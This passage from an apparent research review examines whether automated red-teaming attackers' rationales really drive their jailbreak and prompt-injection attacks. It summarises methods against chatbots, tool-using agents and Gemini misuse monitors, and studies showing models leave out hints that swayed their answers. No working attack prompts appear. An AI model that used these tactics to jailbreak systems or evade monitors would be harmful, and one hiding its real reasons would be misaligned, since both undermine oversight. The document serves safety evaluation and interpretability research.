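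An attack's success also depended on the target. In an early run, the team trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then replayed the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer. *Jailbreak-R1* reports a similar result, in which extra training against Llama 2 raised the attacker's success rate on that model by 3.8%, while its performance against Llama 3 fell by 4.3%. If a hurried message works on one chatbot and fails on another, "it appealed to urgency" is at best a partial explanation, because it leaves out what makes the first chatbot susceptible.

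DialTree trained only against a model with one billion parameters and later succeeded in 71% of test cases against Claude 4 Sonnet. It adapts its messages to each target's responses, so its skill at finding attacks transferred. This isn't a counterexample, because it doesn't show that the same prompts would have worked on both models for the same reasons.

Wallace and colleagues print fragments of GPT-Red's reasoning, but they don't remove it, change it or check its accuracy in any of their experiments. They measure how often the attacks succeed, how well the attacks transfer and how much training on them improves other models. They explain the success of one family of attacks by the target's behaviour, since it treated planted text as its own earlier thinking.

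### Can reasoning learned post hoc become a real plan?

An attacker model trained on rationales that were written after the prompts may still learn to use its reasoning as a plan. When the model runs, it generates the rationale first, and each word of the prompt is conditioned on it. Because the training rationales were meant to fit their prompts, the model could learn to write an urgent message after a plan to use urgency. The rationale would then shape the prompt.

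*Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (Wang, Que and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this from ordinary writing tasks. The researchers took good stories, essays and answers, had a model draft the thinking that might have produced each one, and revised each draft piece by piece, keeping whichever version made the finished text most probable. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the results scored 87.48 on a test of creative writing. It scored 73.73 without this material, but that comparison also removed the finished texts. In a better comparison, which kept the texts but used the unrevised first drafts of the thinking, the model scored 84.48. The quality of reasoning reconstructed from a finished text can therefore affect what a model later writes. However, the revision process selected thinking that made the text probable, without access to what the human writers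 had actually thought.

Rewarding an attacker for success will also strengthen accurate reasoning about its target, if that reasoning leads to better prompts. This effect should be greatest for an attacker like GPT-Red, which receives the target's responses and faces many different targets, so relying on one explanation will not always work. The effect is weaker when the attacker has an easier route to the reward, such as running a script that tries many wordings. The reward also doesn't favour a correct explanation over an incorrect one when both lead to equally successful prompts.

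Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model, on eight tasks where reasoning had almost no influence on its answers. After reinforcement learning, the influence score reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the solutions. They also raised the score by adding it to the reward, with little change in accuracy. The stronger model wrote its solutions forwards, to teach someone how to reach the answer, so the result may not carry over to Jailbreak-R1's examples. The work does show that developers could reward an attacker for using its reasoning. Rewarding it for being right about the target would be harder, because someone would first have to find out why the prompt worked.

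Training records can't show whether a particular attacker uses its rationale to plan a prompt or merely writes one, because both kinds of attacker could learn from the same examples and receive the same rewards. The records show even less about the target, since even thousands of successful prompts with their rationales don't establish whether the features named in the rationales made the prompts work.

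## What happens when the reasoning is removed, rewritten or not followed

Researchers can learn more about whether an attacker uses its rationale by changing the attacker than by reading its training records. Some have run ablations, removing the reasoning and measuring how often the attacks still worked. Others have trained copies of one attacker on different versions of the reasoning, or compared prompts that follow the planned strategy with prompts that depart from it. Most of these experiments measure only the success rate, so they give only indirect evidence about whether the reasoning explains why a prompt works.

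### Removing the reasoning

In an early ablation of PAIR, Chao and colleagues deleted the instructions for the "improvement" field, in which the attacker assesses its new prompt against earlier ones. The attacker was the open model Mixtral and the target was Vicuna-13B. PAIR's success rate on 100 requests fell from 93% to 87%, and the average number of queries per success rose from 13.0 to 14.7. Chao and colleagues call the decrease small and suggest that chain-of-thought reasoning improves the attacker's search.

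A difference of six requests in 100 is weak evidence. If the two runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 14 points. Elsewhere in the same paper, the success rate for what appears to be the same attacker and target is 88%, so two runs of the full system differ by almost as much as the full and reduced systems do.

PAIR's design also makes it hard for this ablation to detect an effect of removing the assessment. Most successes came in the first or second round, and in the first round the attacker has no earlier prompt to assess. PAIR also tries up to 90 prompts per request, which can hide a drop in the quality of each prompt. If removing the assessment lowered the success rate of a single prompt from 10% to 8%, the chance of at least one success in 90 independent prompts would still be above 99.9%.

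Removing the example attacks from the attacker's instructions lowered the success rate more, from 93% to 76%. Chao and colleagues noticed that the prompts became more direct and less creative. On these figures, the attacker relied more on the examples people had given it than on its own assessments.

*SIRAJ*, published by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Santa Cruz in October 2025, reports larger differences. The targets are software agents that can use tools such as email. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, got three attempts at each test case. The success rate counts only cases that the agent had refused before the attacker rewrote them.

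| Model running the target agent | Attacker without reasoning | Attacker with reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 20.7% | 25.9% | 5.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 25.5% | 7.9 points |
| o4-mini | 23.3% | 36.8% | 13.5 points |

Judging by other published rates from the same tests, each figure is based on only about 130 to 190 refused cases. The smallest difference could therefore be due to chance, but all three differences are in the same direction.

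Because the agent sees only the prompts, this comparison loosely supports the premise that the rationale shapes the prompt. Prompts written after reasoning were better on average, but the comparison doesn't show that they contained the strategies the attacker had named, or that those strategies changed the agent's behavior. The effect also depends on the attacker, since in Jailbreak-R1's comparison thinking helped only after fine-tuning.

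### Other ways reasoning could help

An attacker could benefit from writing a rationale even if everything in the rationale about the target were wrong.

Some of the benefit of writing out reasoning could, in principle, come from the extra computation rather than the content of the reasoning. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of processing for each token it produces, so an attacker model that writes 500 words before its prompt has done much more processing when it starts the prompt than one that starts immediately.

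Reasoning could also improve the drafting. The attacker in *SIRAJ* has to keep the original test case's intent, lead the agent through the expected tool calls and fit its text into an email or another document. An attacker that lists these requirements first is less likely to miss one, so its reasoning could improve the prompt even when it misjudges how the agent will respond.

A third possibility is that reasoning helps merely by making the attacker less repetitive. Suppose each tactic works on a random 20% of test cases, independently of the other tactics, and always fails on the rest. An attacker that uses the same tactic in all three attempts succeeds on 20% of cases, while one that uses three different tactics succeeds on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The success rate more than doubles even though no single prompt has improved, and the attacker need not know which tactic suits which case.

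These effects can occur together, and a correct diagnosis of the target could add to them. Removing the reasoning takes away the computation, the notes, the variety and any correct diagnosis at once. To separate their effects, researchers would have to change the content of the reasoning while keeping the amount the same.

Similar success rates can also hide differences in the quality of explanations. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a system that must state why an attack should work before writing it. When they removed the component that audits these explanations and the system's other findings, success during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%. But success fell by 17.8 points when the system used its stored explanations to attack new cases with one attempt at each.

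### Rewriting the reasoning in the training data

The *SIRAJ* team also trained several versions of Qwen3-8B to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They had R1 attack agents that ran on GPT-5-mini, kept the attacks that succeeded, and gave each version 1,950 examples. The versions differed in what reasoning, if any, came with the prompts.

Some of the examples used a format with four parts:

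- what the test case is meant to do
- why the original test case and any earlier attempts failed
- which strategies to use now
- how to carry out those strategies

The second part is a claim about the target, while the third and fourth describe the attacker's plan. The strategies come from a fixed list that includes urgency and appeals to authority.

The table gives each version's average success rate after this training across five kinds of target agent. Three had ordinary instructions, and two had instructions to put safety first.

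| What the small attacker learned to write before its prompt | Where the example attacks came from | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | R1 using the four-part format | 36.4% |
| R1's ordinary reasoning | R1 without the format | 37.9% |
| GPT-5's four-part version of that reasoning | R1 without the format | 40.7% |
| R1's full reasoning | R1 using the four-part format | 46.1% |
| R1's four-part summary of its reasoning | R1 using the four-part format | 48.1% |

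The first and last rows make the best comparison because both sets of example prompts came from R1 using the four-part format, but only one set included R1's summaries. The attacker trained with the summaries did 11.7 points better. This is stronger evidence that the rationale shapes the prompt than the earlier comparison of Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning, because the gain came from adding a particular kind of text to similar prompts.

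R1's summaries were shorter than its full reasoning, yet the attacker trained on the summaries did slightly better. The team thinks this is because the full reasoning was wordy and departed from the four-part format more than 40% of the time, whereas the summaries kept to it 98.6% of the time. The result also counts against the simplest version of the extra-computation explanation, in which longer reasoning is always better, although even a short summary gives an attacker more computation than no reasoning.

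The ranking varied by target. Against GPT-5, the attacker that had learned to write no reasoning succeeded in 46.2% of cases, ahead of the one trained on R1's full four-part reasoning, at 44.6%. The attacker that used summaries still did best, at 53.3%.

GPT-5 rearranged R1's reasoning into four parts after R1 had finished its attacks, which is the closest thing here to a test of reasoning rewritten after the event. The team showed GPT-5 only R1's reasoning, to stop it from inventing new content. The attacker trained on GPT-5's versions did 7.4 points worse than the one trained on R1's own summaries.

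The two attackers also learned from different attacks, so that gap can't all be attributed to the rewriting. R1 itself succeeded more often with the format, averaging 50.7% compared with 45.2% without it. The team attributes the gap to the weaker strategies in R1's unformatted attacks. A fairer comparison is between GPT-5's versions and the ordinary reasoning they were based on, because both came with attacks from R1 without the format. In that comparison, rearranging the reasoning raised the success rate by 2.8 points, from 37.9% to 40.7%.

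The researchers did not check in any of these versions whether the explanations were correct. They kept R1's explanation of an earlier failure if R1's next attack succeeded, so the small attacker may also have learned from wrong explanations that happened to come before a working prompt.

### Paying for the format

After this imitation stage, the *SIRAJ* team trained the best version further with reinforcement learning. The reward was a weighted sum:

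reward = 1.0 × success + 0.5 × intent + 1.0 × layout + 0.5 × four parts

The success score is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it does not. The intent score is highest when the rewritten test case keeps the risk and purpose of the original. The team calls this score faithfulness, but it does not measure whether the reasoning reflects how the model produced its output. For layout, the attacker gets 0.5 if it puts its reasoning in the marked section and another 0.5 if the reasoning has all four parts.

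As in Jailbreak-R1's training, no part of the reward depends on whether the reasoning is accurate. Once the attacker uses the format in every attempt, every attempt gets the same format rewards.

Rewarding the four parts still raised the average success rate by 1.2 points. The finished attacker averaged 51.2%, half a point more than R1 using the same format, and against GPT-5-mini it wrote about a third as much text. The format evidently helps produce attacks, perhaps because the third and fourth parts make the attacker settle on a plan, whether or not the diagnosis in the second part is right.

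*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reward. One model plays both attacker and defender, and writes hidden reasoning before it acts in each role. The model gains points if a program can separate the reasoning from the answer and loses points if it cannot. The scoring otherwise ignores the reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that models that did not reason at first learned to do so, and that this strengthened their play.

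### Refining an attack or just repeating it

If an attacker's diagnosis of a failure is useful, a prompt revised using that diagnosis should do better than a fresh attempt that ignores the failure. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts, because repetition alone can raise the success rate, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out.

*SIRAJ* reports this comparison with R1 as the attacker and three attempts per test case. R1 succeeded in an average of 39.2% of cases across three agents when the attempts were independent, 44.9% when its input included its earlier prompts and the fact that they had failed, and 51.2% when the input also included the agent's actions and replies.

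R1 reasoned in all three conditions and had the same number of attempts, so the gains came from the information it was given. The first gain, of 5.7 points, may come from variety, because an attacker that is shown its failed prompts can avoid repeating them. The second gain, of 6.3 points, is harder to explain that way and suggests that R1 adjusted its prompts to the particular agent rather than relying only on general expectations about language models.

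This still doesn't show that R1's stated diagnoses were correct, or that information reached the next prompt through them, since the agent's response could also affect that prompt directly.

Larger tests of refinement have produced conflicting results. In the comparison by Wallace and colleagues, refinement beat independent attempts, most clearly with many queries. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports the opposite result in an appendix, from Google researchers' tests of classifiers that monitor Gemini for misuse.

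Google's attacker had up to ten turns to get a harmful answer from the target without triggering the monitor. At each turn, it could see its history, including whether each earlier attempt had got past the monitor and whether it had jailbroken the target. The team ran the attack 20 times on each of 100 requests. If M of the 20 first turns succeeded, they estimated the chance that at least one of T independent first turns would succeed as:

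1 − (1 − M/20)ᵀ

For a request where four of the 20 first turns worked, ten independent attempts would have about an 89% chance of at least one success. Added up over the 100 requests, independent attempts beat refinement at every number of turns above one. With so few runs per request, the formula tends to underestimate the success of independent attempts, so its bias doesn't explain why they came out ahead.

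Starting over worked better than having the attacker refine its prompts based on what it concluded from its failures. This held after the team improved the attacker's instructions, which raised its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. Refinement did better only when the attacker also saw three random attacks, successful and failed, from other runs, and the advantage was negligible. The team dropped refinement and used single attempts for its main results.

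The difference in feedback may explain much of the disagreement. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues tested saw how the target had behaved, while the Google team describes giving its attacker results that mainly showed whether each attempt had succeeded. The gains in *SIRAJ* fit this explanation, since they were largest when R1 saw the agent's behaviour. But the tasks and models also differed, and no one has varied the feedback alone across the two systems.

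The Google team notes that its finding doesn't contradict the work on PAIR, because Chao and colleagues did not compare PAIR with repeated first attempts. PAIR's successes after revising a prompt are therefore not evidence that its assessments of earlier prompts helped, since fresh first attempts might have succeeded just as often.

Attacks on more recent models show a similar pattern of early successes. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), TAP, a branching relative of PAIR, had 477 successes against Fable 5 and 670 against Fable 5.1. Of these, 247 and 364 respectively came at the first step. TAP's yield had dropped sharply by the third step, and the strongest attack on Fable 5.1 used no refinement.

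Refinement could still help despite that pattern, because the easiest requests succeed first and drop out, leaving harder ones for later steps. The same pattern would appear if every attempt were independent. But it does affect how much a rationale can draw on evidence about the target, because when an attack works at the first step, the attacker wrote its reasoning before receiving any response from the target.

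### When the prompt departs from the strategy

None of these experiments show whether the prompts did what the rationales said they would. The checker in TreeTeaming (March 2026) tests this directly by comparing each test case with the strategy given to the model that built it. Li and colleagues measured success with and without the checker, and separately for the cases it rejected.

| Test cases | Success against Gemma-3 | Success against GPT-4o |
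|---|---|---|
| All cases, with no checker | 86.2% | 78.8% |
| Rejected cases only | 28.4% | 14.6% |
| Cases produced with the checker in use | 92.0% | 87.6% |

These rates imply how many cases departed from the strategy, if we assume that the on-strategy cases in the run without the checker succeeded as often as the cases in the run with it:

off-strategy share = (rate with checker − rate without) / (rate with checker − rate of rejected cases)

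For Gemma-3, this is (92.0 − 86.2) / (92.0 − 28.4), or about 9.1%. For GPT-4o, this is (87.6 − 78.8) / (87.6 − 14.6), or about 12.1%. The assumption could be wrong, for instance if using the checker also changed how the system chose or improved its strategies.

A human check gave a similar result. An annotator judged that 173 of 200 randomly chosen test cases carried out their strategies and 27 (13.5%) did not. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the prompt carries out the named strategy. However, the builder in this system receives the strategy as an instruction. An attacker that writes both the rationale and the prompt may follow its plans more or less closely than this.

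The checker rejected only three of the 173 cases that followed their strategies, but it passed 15 of the 27 that didn't. About 8% of the cases it approved were therefore off-strategy, according to the annotator, so TreeTeaming's recorded success rates don't isolate the effect of following the strategy as well as Li and colleagues intended.

Li and colleagues conclude that "strategy fidelity is predictive of attack effectiveness". They are right that a case the checker rejects will probably fail, but this does not show that it fails because it departed from the strategy.

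The rejected cases may simply have been worse, and Li and colleagues call them "low-quality". In a harmless test, for example, the strategy might call for a comic strip about a customer asking for a café's secret dish, but the image tool might produce unreadable panels. The checker would reject the image, and the chatbot would not reveal the dish. Poor execution would have caused both the mismatch with the strategy and the failure. A clear image that followed a different plan might have worked.

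The request itself could also explain both why a case doesn't match its strategy and why it fails. Some requests are hard to fit into a given strategy, and the target may refuse those same requests more firmly. Or the builder might tone down an objectionable request, so that the case no longer matches the strategy and no longer gets a harmful answer.

There is separate evidence that execution matters in this system. When Li and colleagues replaced the model that builds the test cases with the stronger Qwen3-Max and left the strategy-writing model unchanged, the success rate against the largest target, Qwen3-VL-235B, rose from 76.4% to 85.2%. When they used Qwen3-Max to write the strategies instead, the rate rose only to 80.6%.

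To show that following the strategy helps, researchers would need off-strategy cases that were as well made as the on-strategy ones and concerned the same requests. The off-strategy cases that the checker missed might have been useful, since they probably departed from their strategies less obviously. If they succeeded as often as the on-strategy cases, the low success of the rejected cases would have more to do with quality than with departing from the strategy. Li and colleagues do not report a separate success rate for the missed cases.

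### The same strategies in different test cases

Another experiment with TreeTeaming compares reusing finished test cases with reusing only the strategies behind them. Li and colleagues took test cases that the system had built to attack DeepSeek-VL and tried them on GPT-4o. Their success rate was 98.6% on DeepSeek-VL and 18.8% on GPT-4o. The team then gave only the strategies to the builder, which made new test cases and refined them against GPT-4o, where they succeeded 81.6% of the time. For strategies found on Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 29.4% for the old test cases and 82.8% for the new ones.

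Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the strategies remain effective even when particular test cases do not. But the result also makes it hard to explain a success by its strategy. The old and new cases used the same strategies, yet their success rates against GPT-4o differed by more than 50 points. Something other than the named strategy, such as details of the images and wording or the chance to retry after a refusal, made most of the difference.

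The experiment has no condition in which the builder refines test cases against GPT-4o without a strategy. This baseline would test whether attacks would have failed without their named strategies. If cases built without a strategy also succeeded about 80% of the time, the strategies would add nothing. If they succeeded 20% of the time, the strategies would be necessary for most of the successes, though still not enough by themselves.

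### Choosing strategies well or at random

If a strategy's content matters to the target, a good choice of strategy should beat a random one. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system that chooses attacks from a library and can combine them. A language model chooses each attack using a record of how well previous attacks and combinations have worked, and writes a justification that links the attack to weaknesses it sees in the test case. Zhou and colleagues say this makes the exploration of strategies interpretable.

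Against GPT-4o, the full system succeeded on 69% of requests. It succeeded on 43% without the record of past results and on 12% when attacks were chosen at random. The full system used 16 queries per request, compared with 24 without the record and 20 with random selection. Zhou and colleagues infer that choosing attacks well requires a language model's knowledge and reasoning.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however. In the same paper, two fixed methods that involve no choosing succeeded on 37% and 39% of requests against GPT-4o, and PAIR succeeded on 53%. Always picking PAIR, which requires no reasoning, would have beaten the language model when the model had no record of past results. The paper does not compare the model with a simple rule that picks whichever attack has the best record so far.

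The ablation supports the premise that strategies affect the target's response, since choosing different attacks changed the success rate substantially. But each "strategy" in the library is a complete method with its own wording, and some run their own search, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the idea each method is named after. It also doesn't test the justifications, because the record could have improved the choices by 26 points just by showing which attacks had worked, without explaining why.

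PAIR provides a slightly more controlled comparison, because its designers assign each conversation one of three approaches instead of letting the attacker choose. An attacker that chooses freely might use one approach mostly on easy requests, which would make that approach look better than it is. When Chao and colleagues tested the approaches separately against Vicuna, the attacker did best with the role-play instructions, finding 82 of the 88 jailbreaks. This is evidence that the instructions changed how Vicuna responded. But the three sets of instructions also contained different examples, which may explain some of the gap.

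Li and colleagues came closer to testing a single feature. They noticed that several of TreeTeaming's successful strategies had something in common, which they named "Attention Diversion". They added a feature of this kind to test images from two older methods. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 3.4% to 87.5% for the first method and from 4.9% to 86.0% for the second. Against Claude 3.5, it rose from under 1% to 51.5% for the first and 47.1% for the second.

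If the old and new versions of the images differed only in the added feature and got the same number of attempts, that feature caused these increases. The name "Attention Diversion" also implies that the feature works by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful request, but the same increases could occur if the feature merely made the images unlike those the model had learned to refuse.

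## Whether written reasoning drives the answer in other tasks

The experiments on attackers mostly measured how often attacks succeeded. Researchers who study question answering have tested more directly whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They plant hints in the question, edit the reasoning, or change the model's activations while it runs. An attacker model writes a prompt instead of an answer, so similar tests could show whether its written reasoning shapes the prompt.

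### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased multiple-choice questions in ways that should not matter, for example by reordering the options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option that the bias favoured, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The models' written reasoning never mentioned the order of the options. When the bias favoured a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for it.

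Turpin and colleagues compared similar cases that differed in the biasing feature, as the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains. They did not edit the reasoning.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added a hint that gave away an answer and, when a model used the hint, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned doing so. According to Barez and colleagues, it did about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

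An attacker model's instructions can also contain hints. PAIR's instructions include sample attacks written by people, and the attacker could imitate one while citing the target's last answer as the source of the idea in its rationale.

Which text the red team can read also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its visible answer. In another 11.8%, it did not acknowledge the hint anywhere. A reader who saw only the visible answers would have found no acknowledgement in about two-thirds of the cases.

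When a model's reasoning omits a hint that changed its answer, the rest of the reasoning may still have mattered. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any explanation in words leaves something out, so the reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result: when a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. They then sampled the reasoning repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model, Gemma 3 4B, mentioned it in at least one of 16 samples in close to 90% of cases. Taking more samples hardly increased mentions of hints in metadata or visual markers.

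The result for the professor's opinion is weaker evidence than it looks. If only 13% of a model's samples mentioned the hint, there would still be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 independent samples did. Likewise, if an attacker writes 90 rationales for one goal, a few may contain its real reason, but a reader couldn't tell which ones.

### Shortening or corrupting the reasoning

For *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues collected a large Anthropic model's reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In separate tests, they cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the text, and replaced it with dots.

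The reasoning changed the model's final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy above the level without reasoning, so extra processing alone didn't explain the benefit in this model. This is some evidence against the idea that attackers benefit from reasoning only because it gives them more computation. However, Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models did benefit from meaningless filler, particularly after training with it.

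How much the model relied on its reasoning was also largely unrelated to how much the reasoning helped. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, from 42% to 43%, yet the model's answers depended on the reasoning more for these questions than for any other set except the algebra problems. The same could be true of an attacker. Removing PAIR's assessments barely lowered its success rate, but a rationale can shape every prompt without making the prompts more successful.

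Models seem to rely more on their reasoning when a question is hard for them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there.

| Questions given to Gemma-2-9B | Accuracy before any change | Continuations classed as following the altered step to a wrong answer |
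|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the school mathematics problems, the model usually reached the right answer despite the altered step. The kind of alteration mattered much less than the task. Similar changes to numbers led to errors about 16 times as often in a hard arithmetic task as in school mathematics.

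In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted a step in a model's reasoning, cut the text off right after it, and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer. Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of one set of logic questions correctly, and corrupting its reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer. On school mathematics, corrupting the reasoning removed nearly all of the correct answer's lead over the alternatives in Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model.

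That seems to conflict with the finding that altering steps had little effect on Gemma's answers to the same kind of problem. But the two results come from different models and different tests. A model may redo the calculation if it can keep writing after the edit, but not if it must answer at once. Researchers testing an attacker would also have to choose whether to let it keep writing, because an attacker that continues its rationale after an edit may return to its original plan.

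### Changing a step inside the model

If editing a sentence in a model's written reasoning changes its answer, the model has followed the new sentence, but it may not have relied on the original to the same extent. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tried to get closer to the model's own process with activation patching. This method replaces some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, with activations from another run.

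The researchers wrote lookup puzzles with invented names, so that the models could not answer from memory. A simple puzzle of this type might contain three facts:

- The teacher of Blick is Dorn.
- The neighbour of Dorn is Vash.
- The neighbour of Pell is Rusk.

The question is who the neighbour of Blick's teacher is. The model writes Dorn as step 1 and Vash as step 2, then answers Vash. The test of step 1 goes like this:

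1. The researchers change the first fact so that Blick's teacher is Pell, and run the model again. It now writes Pell as step 1.
2. They save the activations at the word "Pell" from one layer of the model.
3. They return to the original puzzle and insert the saved activations at the point where the model wrote "Dorn". The written word stays the same.
4. They let the model continue and check whether it answers Rusk.

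If Blick's teacher is Pell, the answer should be Rusk. The step passes only if the model answers Rusk, a criterion called flip-to-target. This is stricter than checking whether the answer changes, because a patch that merely disrupted the model would often produce some other name.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane built 250 puzzles with two to six steps and, for each model, kept the ones it solved correctly in the required format. Qwen3-4B solved 224. The table shows how often each change led Qwen3-4B to the predicted answer. They patched the written step at the eighth of the model's 36 layers.

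| What the researchers changed | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The word in the written step | 88.2% |
| Activations at the original fact in the question | 83% |
| Activations at the written step | 76.9% |
| The same activations inserted at a random place | 11.3% |
| Activations after the model had answered | 0% |

The random-place control shows that the new activations usually had to be at the written step to have this effect. In another control, the researchers patched in a name from a different puzzle, and the model answered with that name in only 1% to 15% of cases. So the patches did not simply make the model repeat whatever name they carried. Together, these results are good evidence that Qwen3-4B used most of the steps it wrote.

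Editing the text had a larger effect than patching because every layer then processes the new name, and the model can reread it and continue from it. A patch leaves "Dorn" in the text and changes only how one layer represents it. In matched cases, 111 answers flipped only after text editing and 14 only after patching. The gap was largest on two-step puzzles, at 20.2 points, and fell to 6.6 points on six-step puzzles. The researchers conclude that text-editing scores are upper bounds on how much a model relies on its reasoning.

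But patching may also miss some real reliance, because the layers below the patched one still process the original word and can pass it on. Even patching the original fact, which is needed to solve the puzzle, produced the predicted answer less often than editing the text did. Part of the 11-point gap may therefore come from the limits of patching.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, and much less on long puzzles. Its rate fell from 68% with two steps to 30% with six, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. This looks like the reverse of what Jia and Mu found, since the written steps had less influence when the puzzles were harder. One possible reason is that Jia and Mu did not require a particular wrong answer, and a struggling model can go wrong in many ways after an altered step. Two models from one family are too few to establish how reliance changes with size.

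A written step can also affect the answer even if the reasoning omits other influences. Wang and colleagues compared models' internal features with and without written reasoning, and removed the features that the two runs shared. This substantially lowered the probability of the model's answer, whereas removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. But some of the important features did not correspond to anything in the written reasoning. A red-teaming model's rationale could therefore pass a patching test and still leave out part of the reason the model wrote a prompt.

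### Reasoning that commits the model to a position

A rationale usually commits the attacker to an approach, which is a looser kind of commitment than a name in a puzzle. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, come closer to this by testing whether models stick to a position. They define faithful reasoning by two conditions:

- **Stance consistency:** the reasoning and the answer support the same position, or the model identifies a reason for changing it.
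- **Causal influence:** when researchers plant reasoning for an opposing position, the position changes in the model's later reasoning or in its answer.

The model has to be consistent with and without the planted reasoning. Suppose it recommends accepting a scientific paper, and the researchers then start its reasoning with an argument that the paper is flawed. It passes if it continues the argument and recommends rejection, but fails if it argues for rejection and then recommends acceptance without explanation.

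Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of the cases, mostly because they were inconsistent after the planted argument. As the conditions are written, a model also fails for keeping its original position, even if it openly rejects the planted argument, so the 49.7% doesn't measure how often the models concealed their reasons.

The models passed 24% of the time on programming tasks and 28% on mathematics, compared with 58% on paper reviews and 70% on legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that an error in mathematics or code forces a model to correct itself, often without saying so, while a legal argument can reasonably proceed in several ways. Choosing how to persuade a chatbot is more like making a legal argument, so these results give slight reason to think that a red-teaming model's written rationale influences its prompts.

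Their training results are less encouraging. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training on examples lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. The attackers in *Jailbreak-R1* and *SIRAJ* went through the same two stages.

Training on faulty reasoning can also teach a model to ignore its own reasoning. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small models on arithmetic problems with one intermediate step, and replaced some of those steps with random numbers. The models learned to calculate from the written step when few steps were wrong, but above a certain error rate they learned to ignore it and work directly from the question. By analogy, an attacker trained on rationales that often didn't match their prompts might learn to write prompts from the goal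 alone. Rationales written afterward to fit the prompts, like those in Jailbreak-R1's examples, may match well enough to avoid this.

### Edits to a checklist or plan

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied the closest parallel to a stated strategy. They had 12 models write an intermediate structure before answering, such as a grading checklist, answers to sub-questions or a record of a program's variables. A fixed rule turned each structure into a final answer. With a checklist, for example, the grade was the total for the items marked true, so the researchers could edit one item and know exactly which grade should follow.

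They first measured how often a model's answer matched its own record, then how often it matched both before and after the record was edited. In fact-checking, the average was about 72% on the first measure and 49% on the second. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own record in 74% of programming problems, but its answer also followed the edited record in only 16%. It apparently worked out the result from the program itself.

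The score before any edits resembles a strategy-adherence check like TreeTeaming's, since both compare two texts the system has already produced. Even if the texts match well, the model might have written the same thing under a different plan.

Training can make a model's answers match its own structure more often without making the model rely more on that structure. When Somov and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to follow edited structures, the share of its fact-checking answers that matched its own structure rose from 72% to 93%, but the share that matched both before and after an edit stayed at about 30%. The training worked better on chemistry grading, where the second share rose from 52% to 73%. Telling models to trust the edited structure helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

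The gap nearly disappeared in most cases when a separate program computed the answer from the structure the model had produced. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the failure came from difficulty applying the rule. But the program also blocks the shortcut of answering directly from the original question, because it receives only the structure. *CASE* (2026) describes an attempt to weaken this shortcut within a single model through training and masking.

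Some attack systems, including TreeTeaming, partly achieve this separation by using one model to write the strategy and another to write the test case. This makes the strategy's effect on the prompt clearer than when one model writes both, but the second model is still given the goal, and its own tendencies can also shape the test case.

### Explanation or useful evidence

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's behaviour. They say an explanation must be sound, affect the answer and disclose the relevant causes. They point out that a model computes along many paths at once, while its written reasoning presents a single sequence. In one study they describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates with memorised sums, but when asked how, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

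"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought reasoning treated it as a way to interpret models. It argues that claims about interpretability should rest on causal tests, such as editing the reasoning or patching activations, not that researchers should stop using chain-of-thought. The same criticism applies to papers that present attackers' rationales as making attacks interpretable.

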